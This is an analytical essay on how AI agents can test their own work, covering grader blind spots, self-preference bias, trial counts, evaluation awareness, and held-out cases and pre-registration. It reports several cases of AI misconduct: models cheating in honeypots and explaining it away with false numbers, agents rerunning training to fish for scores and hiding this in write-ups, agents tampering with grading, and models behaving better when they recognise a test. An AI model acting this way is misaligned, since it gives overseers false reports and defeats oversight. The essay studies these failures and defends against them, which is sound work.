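Suppose a contract allows returns "within 30 days", and an agent wrongly assumes that this excludes the thirtieth day. It writes a program that rejects returns made on that day and a test that expects the rejection. The program passes the test because both contain the same mistake.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $w$ be the share of solutions that are wrong and $d$ the share of wrong solutions that a check catches. If correct solutions always pass, the share of passing solutions that are wrong is

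$$\frac{w(1-d)}{(1-w)+w(1-d)}$$

If an agent writes 100 solutions and 30 are wrong, a check that catches 80% of the errors rejects 24 solutions and passes the other 6 along with the 70 correct ones. Then 6 of the 76 passing solutions are wrong, or 8%. A check based on the same misunderstanding as the solutions might catch only 20% of the errors. In that case 24 of the 94 passing solutions are wrong, or 26%, which is hardly better than the 30% without any check. The weaker check also makes the results look better, because 94% of the solutions pass instead of 76%.

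A second check helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If the first check catches 80% of the errors and the second catches 80% of the rest, fewer than 2% of passing solutions are wrong.

Using a model from another company may not be enough to get different blind spots. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two laboratories failed the same task of following a company's policies, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so this is weaker evidence than an independent study. Still, models trained on similar text could plausibly misread a policy in the same way.

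### Preference for one's own output

A grader may also favour its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) defines *self-preference* as scoring one's own outputs higher than others that people consider equally good. The comparison with people's judgements matters because the model's own answer might actually be better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing each model's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of that same answer. Several models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, even after the researchers accounted for the order of the answers and for how generous each judge was.

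The researchers did not tell the judges who had written the answers. When they revealed the authors, the bias fell by about 8%. Leaving out the author's name is therefore less useful than it sounds. A model can favour its own writing without recognising it, because it may prefer the kind of answer it tends to write.

Other models may share those tastes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, or models that behaved similarly. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), however, judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. Where the bias is strong, an agent that grades itself could reject a better solution in favour of its own.

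People can also be too trusting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in *honeypots*, test environments with a tempting way to cheat. The automatic grader marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations made this look like a fault in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in its code differed from those it said it had used. A grader that relied on the model's account would have passed these solutions.

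### How many trials are enough

An agent that has never seen itself fail may not have looked often enough. Suppose its true failure rate is $p$ and its trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

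After 100 trials without a failure, the agent can rule out failure rates above about 3%. To rule out rates above one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails. This is expensive for long tasks. One attempt at an OWE-Bench task cost $105 on average with Claude Fable 5.2, so 3,000 attempts would cost about $315,000.

The trials must also be separate samples of the situations the agent will meet. Running 30 scripts 100 times each makes 3,000 trials, but they reveal little about situations none of the scripts cover. If the agent fails only when a file contains two conflicting dates, and no script includes such a file, repeating the scripts will never expose the failure.

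Repetition can also inflate a result when an agent reports only its best run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training models. Both made little progress and began rerunning nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

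If the scores of a useless method vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. An agent may still choose its best attempt by comparing scores, as the OWE-Bench results show. But it should then retest that attempt on new cases, because its first score is probably too high.

### When testing changes the behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and it is hard to predict whether it will behave better or worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this recognition, points out that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

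Peralice added one line to the start of a honeypot prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.1 may have been unaffected by being tested, or it may have already recognised the test without the extra line.

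Models seem to represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use a model's activations to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models studied. This result does not show that the models acted on the difference. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly in some experiments but had almost no effect on its answers in others. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so an agent cannot rule out such recognition by searching its copies' reasoning for the word "test".

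*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a new model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Developers can alter a model's activations to try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested, but an ordinary agent cannot do this to its copies. It can reuse prompts from its log of real work, which should look less artificial than invented ones. It can also compare how often a behaviour occurs in the test and in the log. If its copies never skip a check in the test but the agent skipped 15% of checks in its logged work, the test is not measuring its usual behaviour.

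Even an instruction unrelated to being watched can affect the result. In the OWE-Bench study, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. It planned its work around the limit and stopped sooner when the limit was shorter. GLM-5.3 worked for about the same time and scored about the same with an eight-hour limit as with a sixteen-hour one. If an agent running on Opus tested its copies with a short limit to save money, it would underestimate what it could do with more time.

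### Hidden cases, outside graders and advance predictions

The most direct remedy for an inflated score is to test on cases the agent did not use while working. Setting aside some of the provided cases is easy, but it does not help with situations that none of them cover. In the extra-hour experiment, Sol mentioned holding out some cases in every run where it had to validate its building designs, compared with 4% of runs with the neutral instruction, but its scores were no better.

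The cases should therefore come from a person or another agent who has read the task description but not the solution. In the returns example, this second reader might include a customer who comes back on the thirtieth day. The agent should also use these cases sparingly. If it reruns them after each fix, it will gradually fit its solution to them, and they will become like any other provided cases.

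When a result can be measured, measurement is a better way to grade it than opinion. Cole and colleagues scored solutions by running programs, comparing shapes and simulating flights, never by asking a language model. When grading requires judgement, a person can estimate how many of the grader's passes are wrong by checking a random sample of them. If 26% are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain about 13 mistakes, which should be enough to expose the problem.

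Published logs let other people find what a summary leaves out. Owen and Bye discovered the repeated training runs by reviewing the agents' submissions and transcripts. In OWE-Bench, reviewers examined all 2,912 attempts and found 38 in which the agent had tried to raise its score without doing the intended work. Some agents tampered with the grading, but this never raised a score because the grading program kept its own copy of the checking code where the agents could not edit it. When an agent tests itself, the test and the log also need to be kept where it cannot edit them.

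Finally, an agent can write down before a test what it will count, how many trials it will run and what result would change its view. Cole and colleagues did this when testing their claim that agents cannot tell how well their work will hold up. For the claim to pass, their plan required, among other things, that agents expect less than half of the deployment gap on each of two kinds of task. Agents expected 27% of the gap on tasks whose hidden cases differed by design, but 55% on tasks whose provided cases came with answers, so the claim narrowly failed one of its tests. Averaged over all the tasks, agents expected only about a third of the gap, and without the plan the researchers could have reported just that average.

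An agent can also use a record of such predictions to correct later estimates for its usual error, but this works only for similar tasks. An agent that subtracted 18 points from every provided-case score would be about right on average across OWE-Bench, but it would overestimate its hidden score on the database task by 36 points and underestimate it on the chess task by 18.
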